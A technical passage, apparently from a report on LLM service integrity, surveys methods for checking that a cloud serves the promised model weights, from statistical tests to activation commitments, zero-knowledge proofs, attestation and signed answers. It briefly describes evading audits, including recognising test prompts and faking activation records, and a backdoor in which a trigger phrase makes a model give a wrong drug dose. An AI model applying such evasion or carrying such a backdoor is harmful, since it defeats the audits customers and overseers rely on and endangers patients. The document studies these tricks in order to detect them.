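A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two genuine copies give different answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. The firm would use their method like this:

1. It chooses about 25 prompts that are typical of its work.
2. It sends each prompt to Cloud B ten times, and runs each prompt ten times on its own copy with the same settings.
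3. It measures the distance between the two collections.
4. It shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new collections and measures the distance again, many times over.
5. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it concludes that Cloud B is serving something different.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

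Here $p$ and $p'$ are two of the firm's answers to a prompt, $q$ and $q'$ are two of Cloud B's, and $k$ is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the firm's answers match each other at 30% of positions, Cloud B's match each other at 34%, and the firm's match Cloud B's at 28%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. It would average zero if Cloud B were running a genuine copy of the firm's model.

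Gao and colleagues tried this on five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using copies they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). With an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could usually detect fine-tuning, even when the new training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

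Swapping in an entirely different model was easier to detect. The test caught every such swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. That exception matters because a cloud provider trying to save money would probably choose a smaller model from the same family.

The method requires nothing from the provider beyond ordinary service, and each audit in the 2024 survey of Llama endpoints cost less than a dollar. For that survey, Gao and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 1% and counted an endpoint as failing only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Some differences were large. For example, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

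*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results. Against quantised copies of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. The same model could also look quite different at two honest providers because they used different serving software. These findings are hard to reconcile with a median power of 77.4%, and the test's power probably depends heavily on the prompts and the model. The firm should treat a pass as weak evidence, and a failure as a reason to ask Cloud B what it is running.

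### Fingerprints from single tokens

Bruckner (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that much shorter answers can identify a model. When asked 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

The full fingerprint uses ten such tasks, including random colours, cities and coin flips, in four languages. Bruckner put each of the 40 combinations to a model 15 or 30 times. To compare an endpoint with a trusted reference, the auditor calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each combination. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answer in common. The auditor accepts the endpoint if the average divergence is below a threshold.

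In July 2026, Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 9.5% with 16. This is the error rate at the threshold where the method accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine models. An audit with 16 combinations takes 240 one-word answers and costs a few cents at most.

Those error rates are probably too optimistic for the firm's purpose. For the genuine cases, Bruckner compared two halves of one model's answers, collected in the same way, whereas a real audit compares two deployments. When Bruckner used a reference from another provider, the method's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The AUC is the chance that a random impostor looks further from the reference than a random genuine copy, so 0.5 would be guesswork. The impostors were also different models, so the 7.3% doesn't measure how often the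 method would notice a 4-bit copy of the right model, which is the substitution the firm has most reason to expect from Cloud B.

The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, because their final word comes from a different process.

### Why the same input gives different numbers

A genuine copy of a model often gives different answers to the same request, even when the software always takes the most probable token, so replaying a request is not a simpler substitute for comparing distributions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to the same model on the same serving software, produced 80 different answers.

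The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but each number inside a language model is a sum of thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the serving software, how many GPUs share the model, and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch.

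A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the other requests in a batch can affect which ones process it.

The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they sometimes change which one ranks higher. The model then writes a different word, and everything after that word may change too. Some software fixes the order of addition so that an exact comparison works, but the verifier must have the same software and type of GPU as the provider. Across two clouds with different hardware, the firm has to decide how much difference to accept as normal.

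### Replaying an answer with a fixed seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes the deliberate randomness and then measures the remaining variation. Software such as vLLM often chooses a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator, which produces the same noise whenever it starts from the same seed. If the firm sets the seed for each request, it can work out which token Cloud B should have chosen.

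The firm doesn't generate the answer again. It feeds the prompt and Cloud B's finished answer through its own copy in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. One innocent difference therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, because the firm always continues from the words that Cloud B actually wrote. At each position it calculates

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t} + T g_{t})$$

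where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise, $T$ the temperature (a setting for how much randomness to allow), and $t$ the token in Cloud B's answer. Suppose the firm's totals are 12.31 for "5" and 12.30 for "10". If Cloud B wrote "10", $\delta$ is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. A token with a total of 9.80 would give 2.51, which rounding would rarely explain. The firm caps extreme values and averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

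Averaging is necessary because even a degraded model usually produces the right token. Over 98% of tokens matched between two honest machines, and often more than 95% still matched after minor changes to the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC for the larger Qwen3 model, which was the hardest case.

| Change to the service | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
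|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The scores are lower if the firm requires a false-positive rate below 1%. At 300 tokens, the AUC restricted to that range is 0.977 for the 4-bit weights and 0.587 for the compressed cache. A paragraph about a drug dose may have only 200 tokens, so Token-DiFR suits a batch of answers better than a single one, and the result will usually come after somebody has read the answers.

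The seed also makes cheating harder. A provider can defeat simpler statistical checks by adjusting a cheaper model's temperature until the answers have the right average probability. Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper model in the same test. To pass, Cloud B would have to know which token the genuine model would choose, and the obvious way to find out is to run that model.

The method adds no computation for Cloud B, but Cloud B must accept a seed and use a sampling procedure that the firm can copy. The firm needs the weights and a GPU. It checks the output in a single pass, which handles several times as many tokens per second as generation because the GPU can process all the positions together.

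At temperature zero there is no noise, so the firm can check any provider of an open model without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference, so their weights may have been genuine.

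### Commitments to the model's internal numbers

A token gives little evidence of which model produced it, because the right and wrong models often choose the same one. Their activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each token, differ even when the tokens match. The provider can send a compressed record of the activations with each answer, and a verifier can compare it with activations from its own copy of the right model.

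*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. The largest values work best because rounding affects them least. TOPLOC finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients at 2 bytes each, whereas storing each value with its position would take 6 bytes. Another 2 bytes hold a number needed to decode the positions, so each record takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262 KB for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B over 32 tokens.

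The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass, finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the record. It mainly counts how many differ in rough size, and the check fails if more than 38 do. Unaltered runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B, and found no false positives or false negatives.

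The margins are narrower for quantisation. Ong and colleagues found only a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect such changes. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, uses a shared random matrix to reduce the thousands of activations for each token to a few numbers, then measures how far these are from the verifier's. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

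Cloud B could defeat both methods by having a small, cheap model generate the answer, running the finished text once through the genuine model, and sending the activations from that run. The record would match even though the genuine model did not generate the answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using activations together with Token-DiFR, which checks how the model chose each token.

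*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the verifier to run the model. The provider computes a commitment to the activations of every layer and sends it with the answer. The verifier then picks some layers and entries to inspect. The provider must reveal those entries with proofs that they match the commitment, and the verifier recalculates them from the model's weights. Because the provider commits before it learns which entries will be inspected, it can't correct only those.

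The chance of detection rises with the share of wrong entries and the number inspected, as with random checks on the blocks of a quantised file. If 10% of a layer's entries are wrong and the verifier chooses that layer, inspecting 30 entries gives a 96% chance of detection. Baser and colleagues focus on the layers that most affect the output, but also pick some at random so that a provider can't safely cheat in the others.

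In tests by Baser and colleagues, their method detected 96.02% of attacks on Llama 2 13B, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. It detected 95% to 96% on three newer models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison favours their method because the attacks included noise in the early layers and small changes to the prompt, which they designed to expose TOPLOC's weaknesses. An honest run should always pass, provided the verifier allows enough tolerance for rounding, but so would a lightly quantised model whose errors stay within that tolerance.

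### Proofs of the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check the model without relying on a sample or seeing the weights. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) describes zkLLM, a 2024 system in which the model's owner commits to the weights and then proves that the model computed its answer correctly with them. A correct proof always passes, and a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of producing a valid one.

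The drawback is that proofs are slow to generate. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that one proof takes roughly 15 minutes for Llama 2 13B with 2,048 input tokens, while the model generates a token in less than 0.1 seconds. Later papers give different figures. Ong and colleagues state that zkLLM needs 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to check it, and estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove. Baser and colleagues give 803 seconds to generate the proof and about 4 seconds to check it. Their figures fit the other sources better, since Karvonen and colleagues attribute the 986 seconds to the commitment.

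The estimate of 23 days is probably far too high. The owner needs to commit to the weights only once, not for every token. One proof can also cover a pass over 2,048 tokens, so the provider should be able to prove a finished answer in about 13 minutes, which is still much too long for the doctor to wait.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer so that many processors can work on it at once. Each layer's proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input. A false proof has about a $3\times10^{-37}$ chance of passing. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, on a CPU. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and a width of 768, Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or 2 minutes on twelve. The firm's model has more than 500 times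 as many parameters. Wang excludes live conversation from NanoZK's scope and suggests using NanoZK for later audits and for important decisions that can wait a few minutes.

Proof systems of this kind also need simpler arithmetic than a GPU normally uses. NanoZK replaces some functions with lookup tables, which had no measurable effect on text quality. But the provider must generate the answer with the same simplified arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues note that this generally rules out fast serving software such as vLLM.

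### How many answers to check

The methods differ in what they judge and how soon. The times for TOPLOC, TensorCommitments and zkLLM below are for Llama 2 13B.

| Method | Provider's extra work | Checker's work | What the result covers | Result before the answer is used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | None | About 500 short answers, half from its own copy | The endpoint during the test | Only as a separate test |
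| Single-token fingerprint | None | About 240 one-word answers | The endpoint during the test | Only as a separate test |
| Token-DiFR | Accepting a seed | One pass on a GPU | A batch of answers | Usually not |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token | One pass on a GPU, 81 ms | One answer | Yes, if the application waits |
| TensorCommitments | 99 ms per answer | 12 ms, without a GPU | One answer | Yes, if the application waits |
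| zkLLM | About 13 minutes | About 4 seconds | One pass over a text | No |

If the firm can't check every answer, it can check a random sample. Suppose Cloud B substitutes a cheaper model for a fraction $f$ of its answers, and an audit of a substituted answer detects it with probability $p$. One random audit then exposes the cheating with probability $pf$ and misses it with probability $1-pf$. If the audits are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-pf)^n$, so the chance of at least one detection is

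$$P = 1-(1-pf)^n$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $p = 0.8$, each audit has a 4% chance of detecting a substitution. The firm needs 74 audits for a 95% chance of detection, since $0.96^{74}$ is just under 0.05. If Cloud B substitutes only 1% of its answers, the firm needs 373 audits. A useful approximation for a 95% chance is $n \approx 3/(pf)$.

The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many answers Cloud B produces, so a busy service can audit a small share of them. But the harm grows with the number of answers delivered while the audits are under way. If the firm audits one answer in a hundred, it will have delivered 7,400 answers by the 74th audit, and about 370 of them will have come from the wrong model.

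If each audit wrongly flags an honest answer 1% of the time, 74 audits of an honest cloud have a 52% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The firm should therefore count alarms rather than act on the first. If it runs 200 audits and accuses the cloud only when there are more than five alarms, it would wrongly accuse an honest cloud about 1.6% of the time and catch the cheating one, at $f = 0.05$, about 93% of the time.

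The formula applies to methods that judge each answer separately. Model equality testing pools all the answers, so if only 5% are substitutes, the pooled distribution barely changes and the test will probably miss them. The audits must also happen at random times, because Cloud B might switch models only at night, and 74 audits at noon would then find nothing.

### Audits that a provider can recognise

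If the test questions are published, a dishonest provider could watch for them and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner replies that an auditor can reword "name a random colour" in endless ways and mix the questions with ordinary traffic, but leaves an experiment with reworded prompts to future work. Mixing wouldn't hide much in the hospital's case, because Cloud B normally receives questions about heart drugs from this customer, and 240 requests for random colours and cities would stand out in any language.

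Model equality testing is harder for a provider to recognise because the firm can use prompts like those it normally sends, although the provider might still notice ten copies of the same question. Spot checks at temperature zero are easy to recognise if the firm normally uses another temperature, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the genuine model only for those checks.

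The best countermeasure is to audit real answers. With Token-DiFR or a record of activations, Cloud B must supply everything needed to check an answer before it knows whether the firm will check it. The firm can then choose answers at random from yesterday's log, so Cloud B can't identify a test from the prompt. This works only if Cloud B cooperates by providing a seed or a record for every request.

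### Models without public weights

The firm can replay answers because it has the weights. A customer of a closed model doesn't have them, so it can't use DiFR, TOPLOC or TensorCommitments. If the customer gets the model through a reseller or a router, it can use the developer's own service as the reference and compare the two with a fingerprint or an equality test. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it assumes that the developer is serving the model it claims to serve.

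A customer can monitor the developer by comparing the service's current answers with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test can do this with last month's answers as the reference. A difference shows that something changed, but not whether the developer updated the model, quantised it or introduced a bug. The reference answers may also have come from the wrong model.

With NanoZK's design, a developer could publish a commitment to secret weights and prove that each answer came from those weights. Like a digest of Cohere's weights, this would show whether the model had changed but wouldn't identify the model. Nobody has run such proofs on a model of commercial size.

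Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that developers use DiFR on their own traffic. They cite a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Such internal checks would help protect customers from a developer's carelessness, but not from its dishonesty.

### Honest quantisation

All the statistical methods detect a difference, but a provider may have a legitimate reason for it. Quantisation saves money, often with little loss of quality, and some providers advertise it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine providers they studied disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. Together disclosed quantisation, and Fireworks disclosed a form of caching.

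The simplest solution is to compare the service with what the provider promised. SiliconFlow would fail a test against the 16-bit Llama weights but pass one against an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertises. The medical firm ordered an 8-bit model, so it should use its own 8-bit file as the reference. It should run that file with the cardiology adapter, chat template and system prompt that Cloud B is supposed to use. A 4-bit substitute would then count as a deviation, but the agreed 8-bit quantisation would not.

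Some differences will be hard to classify as either rounding or degradation. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest implementation of the larger Qwen3 model differed from their reference about as much as a compressed cache did. They recommend choosing a small, deliberate change that the customer would still accept, measuring its effect, and flagging any larger difference. The contract should specify that limit, because the customer can't expect to find it in standards or regulations. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of these and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's perspective.

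### Identity without lineage

If Cloud B passes these tests, the firm has evidence that the model in service behaves like the firm's own copy. The tests don't show how the model was made, because models with different histories can behave alike, for instance if a developer trained one to imitate the other.

In Bruckner's data, a model's behaviour is only loosely related to its ancestry. The nearest fingerprint identified a model's family correctly in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B derives from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to the Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because later training had changed its behaviour.

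Palmyra X5 is the opposite case. The company Writer markets it as its own model, but its fingerprint was as close to that of one of the open Qwen3 models as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. That is good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but it doesn't show whether Writer adapted Qwen's weights, trained on Qwen's answers, or routed requests to Qwen.

Tests of behaviour can also miss a planted change that rarely shows. If someone altered the model to give a wrong dose whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, 25 ordinary prompts would almost certainly not contain that phrase. A full proof against the firm's commitment would reveal that the weights had changed.

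Baser and colleagues state that their commitment checks do not establish provenance, so the firm still needs the signed records tracing its 8-bit file back to the base model. Those records cover the file's history up to its delivery to Cloud B, and the output tests provide evidence that Cloud B is using that file.

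## How much checking fits into a request

A doctor who asks about a dose will wait a second or two for the answer to begin. Some of the checks take longer than that, but most of them can run before the doctor asks or after the answer arrives. The table lists the checks for the hospital's case, with the firm's 70 GB model on one GPU. "Measured" figures were timed on real hardware, "scaled" figures are calculated from a measured speed or a test of a different size, and "assumed" figures are plausible but unmeasured.

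| Step | When it runs | Time | Basis | Delays the first token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the manifest's signature and log proof | Load | A few ms | Assumed | On a new replica |
| Hash the weights on eight cores | Load | 4.4 s | Scaled | On a new replica, unless it overlaps with the download |
| Copy the weights to the GPU, encrypted | Load | 6.2 s | Scaled | On a new replica |
| Release the decryption key | Load | 0.2 s | Assumed | On a new replica |
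| Hash the cardiology adapter | Each adapter load | 0.1 s | Scaled | If the adapter isn't loaded yet |
| Obtain signed reports from processor and GPU | Load and session | 0.7–1.6 s | Measured | On a session's first question, unless requested early |
| Verify the processor's report | Load and session | Under 7 ms | Measured | As above |
| Verify the GPU's report online | Load and session | 0.1–0.5 s | Assumed | As above |
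| Check five retrieved passages | Request | Under 1 ms | Assumed | Yes |
| Prove that Cloud C searched properly (optional) | Request | 0.25 s | Scaled | Yes |
| Sign the answer | Answer | Under 0.1 ms | Assumed | No |
| Audit a sampled answer with TOPLOC | Afterwards | 81 ms | Measured, on a smaller model | No |

The GPU's evidence is of little use without confidential mode, which requires the encrypted copy, though the copy itself isn't a check. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured 11.26 GB/s for this transfer on NVIDIA's B300, compared with 55.48 GB/s without protection. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found 4 to 11 GB/s with the memory setting that is normally fastest, and 15 GB/s with one that is normally slower.

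### A warm replica

Suppose Cloud B's server loaded the model last night. The hospital's software requests evidence when the doctor opens a patient's record, so the check usually finishes before the doctor has typed a question. Each question then needs only the check on the retrieved passages and a comparison with the result in memory. If Cloud C also has to prove its search, every question takes about a quarter of a second longer.

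NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. Fresh evidence for each session adds little delay if the software requests it early.

Confidential mode is likely to slow the answer more than the checks do. In NVIDIA's tests on B300 GPUs, it reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% on busy servers with the same type of GPU. Verma and Drean found that the time between tokens rose by 1% to over 100%, with the largest increases when few people were using the server.

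Much of this variation comes from the serving software. After each token, the GPU copies the result back to the CPU. Without protection, vLLM can prepare the next step during that copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks vLLM and the GPU may sit idle. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang that waits for the copy in a separate thread. If an unprotected server takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds. A 30% slowdown adds 1.2 seconds, which is longer than all the checks on a warm replica take after the session has opened.

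### A new replica during a surge

Suppose Cloud B is full and Cloud A has to start another copy of the model. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists 12 steps from signing a model to serving it. The first four, which include encrypting the weights and registering reference values, happen in advance. The other eight happen during start-up. Kubernetes picks a machine, a confidential virtual machine starts and gets the key from the broker, and only then can the server read the model and accept traffic.

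With this order, the hospital needs a second round of evidence because the server hasn't yet read the weights during the first round and can't include their digest. The table compares a well-arranged start with a poorly arranged one. Neither includes the time to launch the virtual machine.

| Stage | Well arranged | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence and key release | 2 s | 2 s |
| Download at 5 GB/s | 14 s | 14 s |
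| Hashing | During the download | 35 s, on one core |
| Loading onto the GPU | During the download | 309 s |
| Second evidence, with the weights' digest | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 18 s | About 6 minutes |

The 309-second figure is scaled from Yin and Wang's test of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 65 GB of files. The default loader took 287 seconds. In confidential mode, transfers within one GPU context (a program's working session on the GPU) run one at a time. A loader that used several contexts at once took 8.4 seconds. Setting up eight workers for it took 5.2 seconds, but a server could do most of that setup during the download. Each figure comes from a single run.

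When the checks are well arranged, the weights reach the GPU before hashing finishes, so the server must refuse all requests until the digest matches. In this case, the checks add about 4 seconds to a 14-second download.

If five more questions arrive each second than the warm replicas can answer, 90 will be waiting after 18 seconds and about 1,800 after six minutes. For an operator with the slow loader, skipping the hash would save only 35 seconds, and replacing the loader would save far more. The firm could also keep one idle, attested replica in each cloud, but it would have to pay for a GPU that goes unused most of the day.

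### Cached results and late revocations

Caching makes most of these times acceptable. Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas, Intel's provenance framework, takes near-constant time to verify components whose results are already cached. Atlas can also start from a saved checkpoint instead of following the whole lineage again.

A cache can keep a match between a signature and a digest indefinitely because the match stays correct, but trust in the signer, the firmware or the release can change suddenly. A verifier that starts from a checkpoint could therefore miss the revocation of an older key unless it checks for revocations separately.

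Let $L$ be the lifetime of a verifier's signed result, or token, and $R$ the longest delay before a revocation reaches the verifier. The hospital may go on accepting a machine after the revocation for up to

$$T_{\max} = L + R$$

Suppose tokens last one hour and the verifier downloads a revocation list every day at 9:00. NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate at 9:01 on Monday. At 8:59 on Tuesday the verifier issues one more token, valid until 9:59, so the hospital accepts the GPU for almost 25 hours after its certificate was revoked. With five-minute tokens, the maximum delay is still 24 hours and 5 minutes. Keeping one-hour tokens but downloading the list every hour reduces it to two hours.

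The time it takes someone to discover the problem adds to the delay. In the LiteLLM case, a daily list would probably have arrived after the malicious package was gone.

A day is a realistic value for $R$. NVIDIA reports the status of its certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and the sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the company's software caches a response until it expires or reaches a time limit set by the operator, whichever comes first.

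A short limit makes an honest verifier request a new response more often, but someone who controls its network could still supply an old "good" one. Requiring the signed response to repeat a fresh challenge would prevent this, but NVIDIA's sample command doesn't include a challenge.

Reference values have no common expiry rule either. According to an IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's reference-value service sends no caching instructions, so each client decides how long to keep a value. If Cloud A's verifier refreshes its values hourly and Cloud B's does so weekly, withdrawn firmware could keep passing in Cloud B for days after it starts failing in Cloud A.

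### Clocks and copies of the log

Token lifetimes also depend on clocks. If the hospital's clock is two minutes behind the verifier's, the hospital accepts every token for two minutes too long and may reject a new token because its start time appears to be in the future. Software usually allows a small tolerance for clock differences, which adds to $T_{\max}$. A large difference can stop the service. Sharif recommends rejecting signed answers whose timestamps are more than 300 seconds off, so if Cloud B's clock were six minutes slow, the hospital would reject every honest answer.

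The hospital's own challenge avoids the problem, because evidence that contains the challenge must have been created after it, whatever Cloud B's clock shows. Expiry inside the cloud is harder to enforce, since a confidential virtual machine often gets the date from its host or the network. Cloud B could set the date back to keep using an expired approval for the weights' key, unless the software uses a time source that the host can't change.

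Copies of a transparency log can differ simply because one is out of date. Cloud A's copy may have 1,000,000 entries while Cloud B's, updated a few minutes later, has 1,000,040. A consistency proof of about 20 digests shows that the longer copy begins with all of the shorter one. If two signed copies have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has signed two conflicting histories. An operator could do this to show the hospital a signature while hiding it from the medical firm.

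Sigstore's *Public instance* describes a monitor that anyone can run to check that the log only grows and that existing entries never change. A monitor that receives only one version of the log can't detect a second, so the hospital and the firm should compare the signed roots they receive.

An out-of-date copy of the log can also do harm. If the firm withdraws a model in entry 1,000,020, Cloud A's copy lacks the notice, so the model still looks current. The hospital should therefore set a maximum age for the log copy it accepts, as it would for a revocation list.

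### When a service is unreachable

Sigstore aims to keep its certificate authority and its log available 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. According to OpenSSF, the operators run test signings from two clouds to detect faults.

Some faults have lasted longer. Sigstore's *Rekor disruptions caused by Trillian issues* (2023) reports about an hour of failed or disrupted signing on 20 December 2023. Sigstore's *Previous incidents* (2024) describes a database lock that disrupted the certificate authority on 8 August 2024. Later that month, requests for older log entries were slow or timed out for about 11 hours. That fault would have affected a cloud that looked up a months-old model signature each time it started a server.

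NVIDIA (2025) sets a target of 99% monthly availability for its attestation service, which allows up to 7.2 hours of downtime a month. The real total could be higher, because NVIDIA doesn't count gaps under 15 minutes, maintenance or outages from cyberattacks. It also measures availability at a health-check address, so the service could count as available while failing to verify evidence. A customer who proves that NVIDIA missed the target gets only a subscription extension.

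NVIDIA's status page (2025) lists the attestation, reference-value and revocation services alongside the NGC model catalogue. It records an NGC fault lasting 2 hours and 40 minutes on 10 June 2025, but not whether the fault affected attestation.

During an outage, the operator has to refuse requests or serve them unverified. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires refusal, so a new server gets no key if the key broker is down or the attestation data have expired. If the operator served requests anyway, an attacker could turn off revocation by blocking the connection to the revocation server. But if Cloud B fails and the firm moves everything to Cloud A, all the new replicas need the verifier at once, and refusing requests during a verifier outage at that moment would leave the hospital with no service.

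A reasonable compromise is to refuse new machines but let those that passed recently continue for a fixed grace period, which adds to $T_{\max}$. A four-hour grace period would have covered the Sigstore fault of December 2023 but not the 11-hour one. The grace period should apply only when the verifier is unreachable, and a machine that fails a completed check should stop at once. The firm should also log every answer given during the grace period and recheck the machines afterwards.

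For a question about a dose, the hospital can set a stricter rule and send the doctor to the published guideline, which is slower but doesn't depend on any of these services. A warning label on an unverified answer would be a poor substitute, since the doctor can't judge the risk.

### Proofs that need no live lookup

Operators can avoid many of these outages by sending the necessary proofs with the artifact or evidence. Models signed through Sigstore carry their certificate and log proof, so Cloud A can verify the signature while the log is down if it already has Sigstore's public keys. But it can't check for later entries, such as a withdrawal.

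Hardware evidence can carry its supporting certificates and revocation data in the same way, a method known as stapling. In the tests by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, stapling increased an Intel TDX request from about 7 KB to 29 KB and an AMD one from 3.7 KB to 5.6 KB. It avoids a download that would probably take longer than the verification itself. Trustee's standard driver for Intel evidence doesn't yet accept stapled data.

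Stapling lets Cloud B choose which revocation response to send. If its GPU's certificate was revoked this morning, Cloud B can still attach last night's response, which stays valid until tonight. The hospital can limit this by rejecting responses older than, say, an hour, but then Cloud B must fetch a new one every hour and depends on NVIDIA's service again.

Local verifiers have a similar limitation. Intel's attestation service can check GPU evidence with its own copy of the verifier instead of calling NVIDIA's, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both on the customer's premises, including at sites with no internet connection. A revocation reaches an offline site only when somebody updates its copy.

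Cohere's encrypted service checks processors in two ways. On AMD processors, a proxy in the customer's environment sends a fresh challenge and checks the evidence itself, using NVIDIA's remote service to help check the GPU. On Intel processors, the proxy accepts a signed token from Intel's attestation service. The AMD method removes a third party from the processor check, but an outage at NVIDIA could still block a new session.

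### Signing each answer

A server core can hash and sign a 200-token answer, about 1 KB of text, in well under a tenth of a millisecond. The signature in Sharif's draft covers the request, the answer, the model's name, the weights' digest, a timestamp and a random number. If the router changes the dose on the way, the hospital's check fails. Cloud B also can't later deny sending the answer, which would help the firm if an audit exposed a substitution.

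The signature doesn't show that the named model produced the answer, because Cloud B could run a 4-bit copy, insert the digest of the 8-bit weights and sign the result with a valid key. To prevent this, the server must generate the signing key inside the TEE and keep it there. The hardware's evidence must cover the public key and the weights' digest, and the measured software must sign only what that model produces. The hospital can then check the evidence once per session and one signature per answer.

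Sharif's draft has a deployment record for this purpose, which contains the public key, the weights' digest and the hardware's evidence. But the draft doesn't require the evidence to cover the key. Cloud B could put genuine evidence from one machine beside a key that it holds on another, and the record would still have a valid signature. Even if the evidence does cover the key, an intruder who takes over the software after start-up, as happened at NEAR AI, could use the key to sign any text.

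Most services stream an answer word by word, but in Sharif's draft the signature arrives at the end, when the doctor may already have read the dose. The application can hold back the whole answer until it has verified the signature, but at 20 milliseconds per token the wait would be 4 seconds. The draft also lets the server sign each chunk with a running hash, so the application could release one verified sentence at a time. Ten such signatures would take under a millisecond in total.

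An auditor may need to check the signature months later. The draft recommends replacing signing keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list 30 days after it is replaced. The provider removes compromised keys immediately, so the auditor has to consult a separate revocation notice to tell whether a missing key was retired or compromised. Once a retired key is off the list, only the provider keeps it, so the hospital should store the public key and the session's evidence with each answer. This takes about 30 KB per session.
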